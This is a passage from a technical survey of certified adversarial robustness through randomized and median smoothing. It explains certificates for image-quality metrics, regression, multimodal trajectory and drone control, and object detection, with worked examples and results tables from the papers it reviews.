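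Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues (2024) found in *Stochastic BIQA* that plain median smoothing badly degrades the metric's performance. Noise hides the fine textures and compression artifacts that quality depends on, and different images get similar scores. To address this, they trained a small denoising network to recover the original pixels, rank images in the same order as human raters, and reproduce the original metric's score for the clean image. The metric doesn't need retraining.

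They tested five metrics on three collections of photographs with human ratings, drawing 2,000 noisy copies of each image. The weak setting had σ = 0.12 and ε = 0.06, which puts the bounds at about the 31st and 69th percentiles. The strong setting had σ = 0.18 and ε = 0.36, which puts them at about the 2nd and 98th. The table gives the results on KonIQ, a collection of about 10,000 images, averaged over the metrics. The loss in correlation is the change in rank correlation with the human ratings, and the certified width is the distance between the two bounds as a share of the metric's range.

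| Method | Correlation loss, weak | Certified width, weak | Correlation loss, strong | Certified width, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median smoothing | 0.25 | 1.3% | 0.38 | 5.3% |
| With a standard denoiser | 0.10 | 1.5% | 0.14 | 6.8% |
| With the specially trained denoiser | 0.06 | 1.0% | 0.09 | 4.3% |

Certified widths are only meaningful alongside a measure of accuracy. On the other two collections, plain median smoothing gave the narrowest intervals in both settings but by far the worst agreement with human raters. If a metric's scores hardly differ between images, they also change little under attack, and a metric that gave every image the same score would have a certified width of zero.

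If the certified intervals of two images do not overlap, no perturbation within the radius can reverse their ranking. On a 100-point scale, the strong setting would typically guarantee the order of two images only if their scores differed by more than about four points, so it could not reliably rank closely matched programs.

At ε = 0.36, attacks on 100 KonIQ images raised the undefended scores by 5.0% of the range on average. The certificate for the new method allows a rise of at most 2.1%, so it rules out a rise as large as that average. The measured rise with the new method was only 0.14%, but Shumitskaya and colleagues had optimized the perturbations against the undefended metric. An attacker who targeted the smoothed version might do better, so the certified 2.1% is the safer figure to rely on.

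The protection makes scoring an image about 300 times slower. The denoiser also transfers poorly to unfamiliar kinds of images. When it was trained on a single collection, the correlation loss on a fourth was 0.07 to 0.13. Training it on all three reduced the loss to 0.04, but it also made the intervals slightly wider.

A later method, *FS-IQA* (Shumitskaya, Vatolin and Antsiferova, 2025), adds the noise to the image's features instead of to the image itself. The large part of the network runs once on the clean image to produce 512 features, and only the small scoring network has to process the noisy copies of those features. Without computing a certificate, an image takes 33 milliseconds instead of more than seven seconds.

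Their comparison also shows how much adding noise to the image itself reduces accuracy. On KonIQ, the rank correlation of plain median smoothing with human ratings fell from 0.66 at σ = 0.1 to 0.38 at σ = 0.25 and −0.04 at σ = 0.5. Mean smoothing and trimmed smoothing scored the same to two decimal places, so for these metrics the choice between mean and median affects the certificate but not the accuracy. The feature-based method stayed at 0.91 throughout, although σ = 0.5 in the features is not the same amount of noise as σ = 0.5 in the pixels.

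The lemma bounds how far the score moves when the features change, so *FS-IQA* needs a further step to get a radius for changes to the image. It divides the feature noise by the largest factor by which the network amplifies tiny changes at x. That factor can be larger at nearby points, so a perturbation inside the stated radius could move the features further than the calculation assumes. The radius is therefore an approximation, and the result is not a full certificate for the image.

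### Percentiles inside other certificates

Median smoothing can also protect a parameter that another method depends on. *Variational Randomized Smoothing for Sample-Wise Adversarial Robustness* (2024) trains a network to choose the noise level σ for each image before an ordinary smoothed classifier labels it. An attacker could try to manipulate this choice, but taking the median of the levels chosen under separate noise confines σ to a known interval, which the certificate for the label must then allow for.

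Conformal prediction uses a closely related test. It returns a set of labels designed to contain the true one with a chosen probability. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) includes a label if its noisy score exceeds a threshold with at least some probability p, which amounts to checking a percentile of the score. To maintain coverage under attack, the method lowers p to the minimum guaranteed by the shift bound. The sets grow because more labels pass, but the same calculation applies to every input.

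Many recent defenses for regression don't provide a certificate. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) average 20 noisy predictions of a vehicle's path and test the result against attacks, but report no certified bounds. On German roundabouts, position noise of 0.25 meters reduced one model's average error under the weakest attack from 5.0 to 1.4 meters, but raised its error without an attack from 0.12 to 0.34 meters. *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) describes research on certifying estimates of an object's position and orientation as relatively limited. The earlier methods it reviews use other approaches, such as correcting the detected keypoints or carrying their uncertainty through to the final pose.

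## Keeping a prediction within a tolerance: trimmed, gradient-based and clustered smoothing

Median smoothing starts from an input radius and returns an interval for the output. Engineers often start instead from the error a task can tolerate, say half a meter in a robot's position, and want to know how large an input perturbation the model can take before it exceeds that error. *RS-Reg* (Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2024) presents a regression certificate for this purpose.

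### An acceptable region and a required probability

The user chooses an acceptable interval for each output coordinate and a probability P. The model is certifiably robust at input radius ε if, at every input within distance ε of the original, each coordinate falls in its interval with probability at least P. The probability is over the noise, which makes the model's output random.

For a single noisy run of the base model, let p be the probability that the coordinate is acceptable at the clean input. The shift bound gives the same radius as for a filter with an adjustable threshold, with P as the threshold:

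ε = σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)).

For p = 0.98 and P = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.77σ. If p is below P, there is no certificate, because the model misses the target even without an attack. At P = 0.5, the formula becomes the radius for a classifier that decides whether the output is in the interval. With several coordinates, the certified radius is the smallest of their radii, so a user can leave out an unstable coordinate, or widen its interval, to get a larger radius for the others.

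P is different from the failure probability α. With P = 0.9, one answer in ten may fall outside the interval even when the certificate is correct. P also applies to each coordinate separately, so if the three coordinates of a position each have P = 0.9, the guaranteed probability that all three are acceptable together is only 0.7.

Averaging many noisy runs should make the prediction more reliable, but this is hard to prove because a single extreme output can move the average outside the interval. Rekavandi and colleagues show that the average of a large sample is approximately normal, but its mean and variance depend on the unknown perturbation, so this result gives no certified radius. They derive a radius for bounded outputs only by assuming that the average of the acceptable outputs is close to the base model's output on the clean input.

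A discounted certificate avoids that assumption by widening the interval for the average. A discount of 200% makes the interval reach three times as far from the clean output. In a simulation with a function of two variables, averaging without the discount gave only slightly larger radii than a single noisy run, and only at points where the assumption held.

### Trimming the extreme outputs

In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues replace the average with a trimmed average. For each coordinate, the method sorts the n noisy outputs, drops the k lowest and the k highest, and averages the rest. The α in α-smoothing is the share dropped at each end, not the failure probability. Dropping nothing gives mean smoothing, and dropping almost half the outputs at each end gives median smoothing.

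The proof counts unacceptable outputs. They can only sit at the two ends of the sorted list, because the acceptable ones fill an interval. If there are at most k of them, trimming removes them all, and the average of what remains must lie in the interval. If there are more than k, the proof assumes that the average fails. So if each noisy output is acceptable with probability at least q, the trimmed average is acceptable with probability at least

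Σ C(n, i) (1 − q)ⁱ qⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k.

This doesn't require bounded outputs or a large sample. The radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is the smallest value that makes the sum reach P.

This example uses 50 noisy runs, P = 0.9 and p = 0.98, and assumes all probabilities are known exactly. The third column shows the effect of trimming when 90% of the outputs are acceptable.

| Share dropped at each end | Outputs dropped at each end | Guarantee when q = 0.9 | q needed for P = 0.9 | Certified radius |
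|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.998 | none |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.62 | 0.936 | 0.53σ |
| 0.2 | 10 | 0.99 | 0.855 | 1.00σ |
| 0.4 | 20 | above 0.999 | 0.676 | 1.60σ |

A single noisy run has a radius of 0.77σ, so dropping 10% at each end does worse than no smoothing. Rekavandi and colleagues calculate that for q = 0.9 and 50 runs, the dropped share must be at least 0.136 to be sure of an improvement. This share has to exceed the 10% of outputs expected to be unacceptable because the actual number of unacceptable outputs varies from sample to sample.

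For the same reason, more samples don't always help. Suppose the method drops the highest and lowest 20% of outputs. If 10% of the outputs are unacceptable, the guarantee rises from 0.93 with 10 samples to 0.99 with 50. If 25% are unacceptable, it falls from 0.53 with 10 samples to 0.26 with 50 and 0.15 with 100.

With very many samples, the required q approaches one minus the dropped share, so dropping more outputs increases the radius. The median is therefore the best choice if only the certificate matters. Zhang and Frank tested trimmed smoothing on three synthetic functions with dropped shares of 0.35 and 0.49, and the larger share was best every time. Trimming less can improve accuracy, because averaging more outputs usually gives a steadier estimate when outliers are rare.

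The main experiment used DSAC\*, a system that estimates a camera's position from a single photograph. Rekavandi and colleagues ran it on three outdoor scenes, with a tolerance of 5 meters in two of them and 1 meter in the third. The smoothed model used 10 noisy runs and dropped 35% at each end. Its score was the distance from the true position, plus a penalty of 1.5 meters if the perturbation was larger than the certified radius. The trimmed model had a better median score than the base model at every perturbation size tested. In one scene it did about as well as *RS-Reg*, which had needed the 200% discount.

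These radii have weak statistical support. The lower limit on p held with only 75% confidence, so up to one limit in four could be too high. It also came from just 100 samples, so no radius can exceed 0.11 in the scene with σ = 0.05. For attacks that change every pixel value slightly, the method divides the radius by about 1,100, the square root of the number of values in each photograph. Images with poor light, an awkward angle or an obstructed view often had no certificate.

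### Where to center the region

Both papers define the acceptable region around the true value, so their certificates guarantee accuracy as well as stability. Computing these certificates requires knowing the true value, which makes them suitable for evaluating a model on test data but not for use in deployment. In the trimmed-smoothing paper, Rekavandi and colleagues therefore have the user set the region around f(x), the base model's output on the unperturbed input.

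Zhang and Frank object that the deployed system reports the smoothed prediction, which can differ from the base model's output f(x). Small perturbations can also distort f(x). Zhang and Frank want the certificate to limit how far the smoothed prediction moves from its own value at x, which anyone can estimate when the model is in use.

They add that moving the older methods' region to the smoothed prediction would invalidate the proofs. This seems too strong, because the trimming argument works for any interval that the user fixes before drawing the certification samples. One batch of samples could supply the center, and a fresh batch could certify the interval around it. Classifier certificates already use one batch to choose a label and another to test it. The centering problem is therefore easier to fix than the second problem they raise, which is that counting outputs inside and outside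 a region ignores how steeply the function changes.

### Using the variance and the gradient

Zhang and Frank return to mean smoothing, but they measure the variance of the noisy outputs as well as their average. Let C be this variance at x, and let T be the tolerance, the largest acceptable change in the smoothed output.

Moving the input by ε has the same effect on the average as reweighting the noisy outputs at x. Noisy copies that lie in the direction of the move gain weight, and the others lose it. The variance of these weights is e^(ε²/σ²) − 1. The change in the average equals the covariance between the outputs and the weights, so it cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations:

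change ≤ √C · √(e^(ε²/σ²) − 1).

Setting the right-hand side equal to T gives a radius of σ√(ln(1 + T²/C)). In the worst case, the base model's outputs rise in proportion to the weights, and therefore exponentially in the direction of the move.

The variance alone does not distinguish a steady slope from variation with no overall direction. Adding the gradient separates them. If the smoothed output has a slope of length G at x, that slope accounts for σ²G² of the variance, and the bound becomes

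change ≤ εG + √(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(ε²/σ²) − 1 − ε²/σ²).

The first term is the change caused by the slope, and the second bounds the change from the remaining variation. Zhang and Frank prove that the worst perturbation points along the gradient, so the user needs only the gradient's length. This makes the method practical, because estimating every component of an image model's gradient would take far too many samples. The user can estimate the length from the noisy outputs without access to the network's internals.

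Suppose the noisy outputs have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and the tolerance is 1 degree. The variance alone gives a certified radius of 0.20σ. If the gradient is zero, the radius grows to 0.52σ, because the output then changes only through curvature. If a constant slope accounts for all the variance, the radius stays at 0.20σ. It can't be larger, because a linear model's output would change by 1 degree at that distance.

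When the output has known limits, the method can also use the mean and the range. The worst-case function is then cut off at those limits, and there is no simple formula. But the function still varies only along the direction of the gradient, which leaves a one-dimensional problem to solve numerically.

The main test was the digit-rotation task, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. Each method used its best noise level. The table shows the percentage of 100 test images that had a prediction within this tolerance of the truth and a radius of at least the stated value.

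| Radius | Mean, variance and range | The same plus gradient | Trimmed smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 81 | 95 | 80 |
| 0.10 | 57 | 95 | 65 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 95 | 39 |
| 0.20 | 1 | 54 | 7 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The mean radius was 0.210 with the gradient, 0.090 without it and 0.120 for trimmed smoothing. A radius of 0.210 covers an attack that changes one pixel by about 54 of the 255 brightness levels. The gradient-based method got its best results at σ = 0.75. Trimmed smoothing got its best radii at σ = 0.06 and certified nothing at σ = 0.5 or above, because too few of the noisy outputs still fell within the tolerance.

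The second task was to estimate a person's age from a photograph to within six years. The mean radius was 2.15 for the gradient-based method and 0.82 for trimmed smoothing. The gradient mattered less here, as the method reached 1.65 without it. Trimmed smoothing failed to certify 59 of the 100 images, but it gave the larger radius on 24.

The two methods offer different kinds of guarantee. Zhang and Frank use the value 0.9 for both, but in trimmed smoothing it is the probability that an answer is acceptable, while in their own method it is the confidence in the certificate. Trimmed smoothing can use exact confidence limits because it only counts successes. Their method's limits on the variance and gradient are approximations that become accurate as the sample grows. When outputs are unbounded, no finite sample can rule out a rare, enormous value that would make the true variance much larger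 than the estimate. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that strict validity is not guaranteed and consider 10,000 samples enough in practice, although the age test used 5,000.

Zhang and Frank also attacked 100 certified digits at σ = 0.5. For two of them, the attack found a perturbation inside the certified radius that moved the output by more than the tolerance. In one case the certified radius was about 2.6 times too large. They attribute the two failures to sampling error, and 2 in 100 is within the 5% they allowed for. For most of the other images, the attack needed a perturbation two to five times the certified radius.

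### When more than one output is plausible

All these methods return a single value near the middle of the noisy outputs, which can be a bad answer when those outputs fall into distinct groups. If half of a car's noisy predictions are "go" and half are "brake", averaging them makes the car roll slowly into the junction, which may be worse than either. Trimming does not help, because neither group is a small set of outliers. A bad average can still be certified, because the certificate only covers its stability under attack.

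The problem is common with stochastic predictors, which are models that produce a different output each time they run so as to represent several possible futures. Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions*, smooth each group of outputs separately:

1. Run the model on noisy copies of the input and group the outputs with any clustering algorithm.
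2. Draw a box around a chosen share of each cluster, such as 85%. The boxes must not overlap.
3. Divide the whole output space into cells by assigning every point to its nearest box.
4. To make a prediction, sort N noisy outputs into the cells and compute a trimmed average within each cell. Return one of these averages at random, with a probability equal to its cell's share of the outputs.

The smoothed model might therefore predict that a car will wait with probability 0.6 and turn with probability 0.4. If a single cell covers everything, the method is the same as trimmed smoothing.

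The theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that the prediction falls in one of the boxes. For one box, suppose that s of the N outputs land in its cell. The model then returns that cell's average with probability s/N. The average lies in the box if trimming removes every output that fell outside it. The contribution of the box is therefore

Σ (s/N) · P(s outputs land in the cell) · P(at most k of these s miss the box), summed from s = 1 to N,

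where k is the number dropped at each end of a group of s. The bound adds up the contributions of all the boxes. Since an output counts as a miss if any of its coordinates is outside, the guarantee covers all coordinates together. *RS-Reg* covers them only one at a time.

An attack can change how often outputs fall in a cell and how often they fall in its box. The shift bound gives a lower limit on the box's probability and both lower and upper limits on the cell's. The certificate then uses the least favorable cell probabilities that add up to 1. A single box has a simple formula, while several boxes require a linear program, which gives a slightly looser bound.

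Bounding each box separately loosens the guarantee. Suppose two cells each receive half of the noisy outputs, and each box holds 90% of its cell's outputs, or 45% of the total. A perturbation of σ/4 could reduce each box's share of the total to 35%. If the cells still receive half each, 29% of the outputs in each cell now miss the box. With 20% dropped at each end and many samples, the guarantee falls almost to zero. But when the shift bound is applied to both boxes together, they must keep 85% of all outputs between them, rather than the 71% that the separate bounds give. Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds can get looser with each additional cluster and leave this problem for further work.

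Sample size matters most for small clusters. A cluster that receives 10% of 30 noisy outputs has about three. Twenty percent of three rounds down to zero, so trimming removes nothing and one stray output can distort the average. The certification step also needs fresh samples, and it divides the failure probability among three confidence limits for every cluster.

The theorem also requires the same cells at every input in the ball, but the algorithm builds them by clustering outputs at the input it receives. A deployed system that clustered again for each input could get different cells after an attack, which the theorem does not cover. The method also needs clusters that separate cleanly into boxes, which is impossible for two interlocking crescents.

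### Steering a drone around obstacles

In one of the experiments, a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, had to reach a goal through either of two gaps between obstacles while wind pushed it around. Its learned controller chose between actions leading to the two gaps. Averaging these actions steered the drone toward the obstacles between the gaps.

In the simulation that Figueiredo and colleagues show in detail, the unsmoothed controller crashed in 36 of 100 flights, trimmed smoothing in 41 and clustered smoothing in 10. Clustered smoothing kept both routes available and reduced the random variation within each. Its maneuvers were no harsher, as average acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stayed close to those of the original controller. The paper's abstract reports 90% fewer collisions than with earlier smoothing, but the drop from 41 to 10 in this simulation is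 76%.

The certificate covers the controller's action at a single time step. It does not guarantee that the drone completes the flight, so the crash counts are experimental, not certified. At larger input radii, the certified probability appeared to drop more for clustered smoothing than for trimmed smoothing.

### Predicting where other road users will go

Trajectory prediction combines most of these difficulties. The output is a path with many coordinates, road users have several plausible choices, and an error can cause a crash.

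Figueiredo and colleagues tested a model that takes a vehicle's last ten recorded positions and predicts its path over the next two seconds. The data came from a driving simulator in which people decided whether to turn left in front of an oncoming vehicle or wait for it to pass. The oncoming vehicle went ahead if the smoothed model gave a probability above 95% that the other driver would wait. If that driver turned instead, the decision counted as risky.

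| Smoothing method | Risky decisions in 200 cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| *RS-Reg* (plain averaging) | 15 | 7.5% |
| Trimmed smoothing | 33 | 16.5% |
| Clustered smoothing | 5 | 2.5% |

Trimmed smoothing did worst here, although its certificate is stronger than plain averaging's. Both methods merged the two possible paths into one and often gave a probability close to 1 that the driver would wait. Clustered smoothing kept the minority of predictions in which the driver turned, so its probability of waiting reached 95% less often.

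The test counts only risky decisions, and a vehicle that always waited would make none, so the result also needs a count of how often each method held the vehicle back unnecessarily. The 200 inputs were recorded drives without an attack, so the test measures how much useful information smoothing destroys, not how well it resists an attacker.

A second comparison measured how far each smoothed distribution of paths was from the base model's noisy predictions, using the 2-Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far one distribution must move to match the other. The average was 3.80 for clustered smoothing, 4.70 for plain averaging and 5.18 for trimmed smoothing. Clustered smoothing therefore preserves more of the model's predictions, but this does not show that its predictions are closer to drivers' actual paths.

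For this model, the proof gives a lower bound on the probability that the smoothed path falls in the certified boxes. For boxes built around 85% of each cluster, the bound rose when the method dropped more outputs and fell as the input radius grew. The perturbation applies to the accelerations and steering curvatures behind the recorded path, so its radius cannot be compared with one measured in meters. The median certificate for pedestrians in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* uses meters but omits the correction for sampling error.

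The reduction in error that Schumann and colleagues measured on German roundabouts is not certified, so a stronger attack could do more damage. The pedestrian and clustered certificates cover every perturbation within their radius, subject to the conditions above, but they limit only how far the prediction can move, so a pedestrian or driver can still do something that no noisy run of the model predicted.

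## Bounding boxes in object detection

An object detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order depend on the image, and noise can change both. Smoothing therefore needs a rule for matching boxes across noisy copies of the image before it can take the median of a coordinate such as a box's left edge. Trajectory predictors don't require this step because they always return the same number of coordinates in the same order, so smoothing can treat each one separately.

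### What a detector returns

Each entry in the list describes one object. It contains the coordinates of the bounding box's top-left corner (x₁, y₁) and bottom-right corner (x₂, y₂), a class label such as "car", and an objectness score, which is the detector's confidence that the box contains any object.

Detectors propose many more boxes than there are objects, and non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the surplus. It discards every box whose score is below a threshold, keeps the highest-scoring box that remains, and deletes any others that overlap it heavily. It then repeats the last two steps until no boxes are left to process. If the threshold is 0.8 and a box's score drops from 0.81 to 0.79, NMS discards that box, and every later box in the output list moves up one place.

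*LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) names NMS, the regression of box coordinates and the matching of boxes by IoU as reasons why guarantees for detectors are hard to obtain. Smoothing treats the whole detector as a black box, so it does not require an analysis of NMS. It only needs the output in a fixed format.

### Turning the list into a fixed set of numbers

Chiang and colleagues convert the list as follows:

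1. Add noise to the image and pass it through a denoiser.
2. Run the detector, including NMS.
3. Put the boxes into bins according to their label and the cell of a 3×3 grid that contains their center.
4. Sort the boxes within each bin by position.
5. Pad each bin to a fixed length with infinite values, which mark empty slots.

Every noisy copy now yields the same slots in the same order. The smoothed detector takes the median of each number in each slot across the copies, and a slot with an infinite median holds no box. By the percentile lemma, each median again stays between about the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles when σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36.

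The bins keep an unreliable detection from disturbing the others. Suppose an image contains two cars, with left edges at 50 and 200, which the detector finds in every noisy copy. A dog further left, at 20, shows up in only 20% of the copies. Sorting from left to right without bins gives these slots:

| Slot | In 80% of copies | In 20% of copies | Bounds on the left edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First car, 50 | Dog, 20 | 20 to 50 |
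| 2 | Second car, 200 | First car, 50 | 50 to 200 |
| 3 | Empty | Second car, 200 | 200 to ∞ |

The medians are correct, with one car in each of the first two slots. But the bounds on both cars are loose, and an attack might fill the third slot. Binning by label puts the dog in its own bin, and the bounds on the cars' left edges tighten to exactly 50 and 200.

### From coordinate bounds to a box certificate

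Chiang and colleagues call a box certifiably correct if its IoU with the true box stays above a threshold, here 0.5, wherever its edges lie within their bounds. As one edge moves and the other three stay fixed, the IoU rises until the edge reaches its true position and then falls, so the IoU is lowest at one end of the edge's range. The worst case is therefore one of the 16 boxes that have each of their four edges at an end of its range, and only these need to be checked. If the ranges of two opposite edges touch or overlap, the box could shrink to nothing, so the worst IoU is zero.

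For example, let the true box run from (100, 80) to (200, 280), which gives it an area of 20,000 square pixels. Suppose the certified ranges are 92 to 112 for x₁, 70 to 95 for y₁, 190 to 212 for x₂ and 265 to 290 for y₂. Three of the 16 candidates are:

| Candidate | Corners | Shared area | Combined area | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest box | (112, 95), (190, 265) | 13,260 | 20,000 | 0.66 |
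| Shifted right and down | (112, 95), (212, 290) | 16,280 | 23,220 | 0.70 |
| Largest box | (92, 70), (212, 290) | 20,000 | 26,400 | 0.76 |

The other 13 candidates all have an IoU above 0.66, so the location passes.

Small objects are much harder to certify. If the median box matches a square true box exactly, the certificate holds only if each edge can move by less than 14.6% of the side length. That is 14.6 pixels for an object 100 pixels wide and 4.4 pixels for one 30 pixels wide. With normally distributed outputs and 2,000 samples, the standard deviation of each edge could be at most about 8.9 pixels for the large object and 2.7 pixels for the small one.

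The label must also stay the same. Chiang and colleagues treat it as a fifth coordinate by giving each class a number, and they certify it only if the lower and upper bounds are equal. If 90% of the noisy copies label a box "car" and 10% label it "truck", the bounds differ and the box fails certification. When the boxes are binned by label, the "car" slot is instead empty in 10% of the copies.

The coordinate ranges are available in deployment, but the IoU test requires the true box, so it only works on labeled data. An image with 50 slots needs 500 bounds, each with 99.999% confidence, so the chance that any of them fails is at most 0.5%. Segmentation has far more outputs per image and requires a more careful correction.

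### Certified precision, recall and average precision

Recall is the share of true objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reported boxes that are correct. The certified versions both count only certifiably correct boxes:

- certified recall divides their number by the number of true objects;
- certified precision divides it by the largest number of boxes that the smoothed detector could report under attack.

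That largest number must count every slot that an attack might fill, including slots that are only possibly non-empty, although Chiang and colleagues describe the counted slots as "certifiably non-empty". With 2,000 samples, a slot counts if it contains a box in at least 102 noisy copies, even if the median leaves it empty.

A lower objectness threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Chiang and colleagues measured five points on the curve and added up the area of the steps between them. For their best configuration, the points were:

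| Objectness threshold | Precision | Recall | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 91.9% | 20.9% | 29.7% | 11.4% |
| 0.6 | 87.3% | 25.3% | 25.9% | 13.3% |
| 0.4 | 81.7% | 29.2% | 21.3% | 14.4% |
| 0.2 | 71.9% | 34.2% | 15.1% | 15.0% |
| 0.1 | 60.3% | 37.9% | 10.1% | 14.7% |

The top row contributes 0.297 × 0.114, or 3.4 percentage points, to the certified AP. The remaining rows together add less than one point.

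### Results on COCO

In the main experiment, Chiang and colleagues ran YOLOv3, a detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass, on 5,000 images from COCO, a benchmark of everyday scenes. They did not retrain the detector. Within an input radius of 0.36, an attacker can change one pixel value by 92 brightness levels, or every value in a 416 × 416 color image by about an eighth of a level.

Smoothing reduced the detector's AP from 48.66% to 32.04%, and the certified AP was 4.18%. Some of the drop to 32.04% may come from how AP was measured, because the five steps stop at a recall of 38%, while the original detector's score may cover the whole precision-recall curve.

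Certified AP understates the result for individual objects because it combines low recall with low precision. At a threshold of 0.2, the smoothed detector correctly finds 34% of the true objects and certifies 15%, so a little under half of its correct detections are certified. Certified precision is also 15%, mostly because an attack might fill many other slots.

Chiang and colleagues also tested the parts of the conversion separately:

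| Bins | Sorted by | Denoiser | AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Objectness | Yes | 17.60% | 1.24% |
| None | Position | Yes | 21.51% | 1.24% |
| Label | Position | Yes | 29.75% | 3.32% |
| Grid | Objectness | Yes | 27.48% | 3.23% |
| Grid | Position | Yes | 28.90% | 2.67% |
| Label and grid | Objectness | Yes | 30.32% | 3.97% |
| Label and grid | Position | Yes | 32.04% | 4.18% |
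| Label and grid | Position | No | 9.49% | 0.44% |

Removing the denoiser cuts the certified AP by a factor of more than nine. Using both kinds of bin more than triples the certified AP. The sorting rule has a smaller effect. With grid bins alone, sorting by objectness gives the better certificate.

The detailed results suggest why. Without bins, lowering the objectness threshold from 0.6 to 0.1 reduces certified recall from 6.9% to 3.8% when the boxes are sorted by position, but raises it from 6.5% to 7.0% when they are sorted by objectness. A lower threshold admits many weak detections that appear and disappear as the noise varies. Sorting by position can put them anywhere in the list, where they displace reliable boxes, while sorting by objectness puts them near the end.

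Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN, which first propose regions and then classify them, did worse despite starting from a higher AP:

| Base detector | Original AP | Smoothed AP | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

The YOLOv3 figures differ slightly from those in the paper's other comparisons. Chiang and colleagues call the result surprising but do not explain it. Since the smoothed APs are similar, the medians must be about equally good, and the difference probably comes from how widely the boxes scatter or how often they disappear under noise.

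Another test varied the input radius on 500 images, with the objectness threshold at 0.8. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Input radius ε | Certified precision | Certified recall | Possible boxes per 100 true objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 89.3% | 16.1% | 18 |
| 0.10 | 63.1% | 13.5% | 21 |
| 0.25 | 41.4% | 10.8% | 26 |
| 0.36 | 28.9% | 9.1% | 32 |
| 0.50 | 15.8% | 6.8% | 43 |

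As the radius grows from 0.10 to 0.50, the number of certified objects halves and the number of boxes that could appear doubles, so precision falls much faster than recall. A larger radius would be less of a problem for a user who mainly worries about missing pedestrians than for one who also worries about braking for objects that are not there.

### How loose the certificate is

Chiang and colleagues attacked their best smoothed detector with Dense Adversary Generation, a method that targets the detector's classification of objects. The attack reduced recall by only 1.1%. At a threshold of 0.8, the certificate allows recall to fall from 20.9% to 11.4%, so they conclude the bound is probably quite loose.

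The test is weak evidence for that conclusion. The attack took 20 steps and estimated the direction of each step from only five noisy samples. A stronger attack might do much more damage. Recall also doesn't count false boxes, which account for much of the loss in certified precision.

The construction loses information because it bounds each coordinate separately, although a detector's errors in the four edges are often related. For example, a detector might always draw a box 100 pixels wide at the correct height, but misplace it horizontally by up to 30 pixels in either direction. Every such box has an IoU of at least 0.54 with the true one. The 16 checks also include a box with its left edge moved 30 pixels right and its right edge moved 30 pixels left. This box is 40 pixels wide and has an IoU of 0.40, so the certificate fails because of a box that the detector can never produce. Center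 smoothing avoids this for a single face box by measuring the IoU distance between whole boxes.

Missing boxes do even more harm because an empty slot counts as infinitely far away. The upper bound is the 1,899th smallest of 2,000 values, so an object that the detector misses in 102 or more noisy copies gets no certificate, even if its box is accurate in all the others.

Misaligned lists have the same effect even when the detector misses no objects. A box whose center lies near a grid line can fall into one cell in half of the copies and the next cell in the other half. Neither slot then holds the box reliably, although it has hardly moved. Chiang and colleagues suggest learning the conversion from data instead of using fixed bins and sorting rules.

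### Other guarantees for detectors

Lébé and colleagues still describe certified defenses for detection as early-stage. Later research has mostly changed the kind of perturbation or guarantee, so its results are not directly comparable with the certified AP on COCO. Defenses against adversarial patches address a different attack, in which the attacker can completely change a small region of the image.

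*COMMIT* (2024) extends median smoothing to detectors that combine several sensors, such as a camera and a laser scanner. These detectors output three-dimensional boxes with three parameters for position, three for size and one for rotation. The attacks are semantic, meaning they change something recognizable in the scene, such as an object's orientation. The method divides the range of possible changes into small intervals, computes a lower bound on the IoU for each, and reports the smallest bound.

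*IoUCert* (Brückner, Mercado et al., 2026) verifies the original detector instead of a smoothed one. It carries ranges of possible values through the network layer by layer and splits the problem into smaller cases when the ranges become too wide, which gives a proof with no failure probability. The detectors it studies predict each box as an adjustment to a preset reference box, so the ranges apply to the box's center, width and height. These ranges exclude some of the impossible combinations of corners that separate bounds on the corner coordinates allow, but finding the exact worst IoU then takes up to 169 checks instead of 16.

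The tighter IoU bounds were over 50% better than those of an earlier method, but they took longer to compute, and overall verification performance was similar. For a small version of YOLOv3 that detects runways in 128 × 128 images, the program proved 42 of 50 images robust to brightness changes of size 0.3, taking about six minutes per image on average. It proved 12 images robust to changes of size 1.0. The model had handled all 50 images correctly without a perturbation.

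These counts provide little information about l2 attacks, because a brightness change alters all the pixels together and so gives the attacker far less freedom than changing each one separately. Brückner and colleagues also limited the method to images with a single object and left interactions between boxes during NMS for future work.

*Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) certifies full-size YOLO models, including the non-maximum suppression (NMS) step. The paper estimates that even basic range propagation could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for such a network, so its method instead runs the detector on randomly perturbed inputs to estimate a region that contains nearly all of its raw outputs. An optimization program then checks whether NMS would keep a correct box for every output in that region. If the program finds an output that fails this check,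 the method uses more samples to judge whether the detector could produce that output, and removes part of the region if it probably could not.

With 37,000 samples, the method can establish with 98% confidence that an object survives at least 98% of random perturbations. An attacker could still search for a perturbation among the remaining 2%, which is why Brückner and colleagues call these certificates unsound. Liu and colleagues claim only the probability, so their result is valid for random noise but offers no guarantee against a deliberate attack.

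The evaluation used 100 COCO images with more than 520 objects and allowed changes of one or two brightness levels. Between 98.6% and 100% of the detections classified as robust withstood a million random perturbations, depending on the model. This supports the claim about random noise but doesn't establish robustness to worst-case perturbations.

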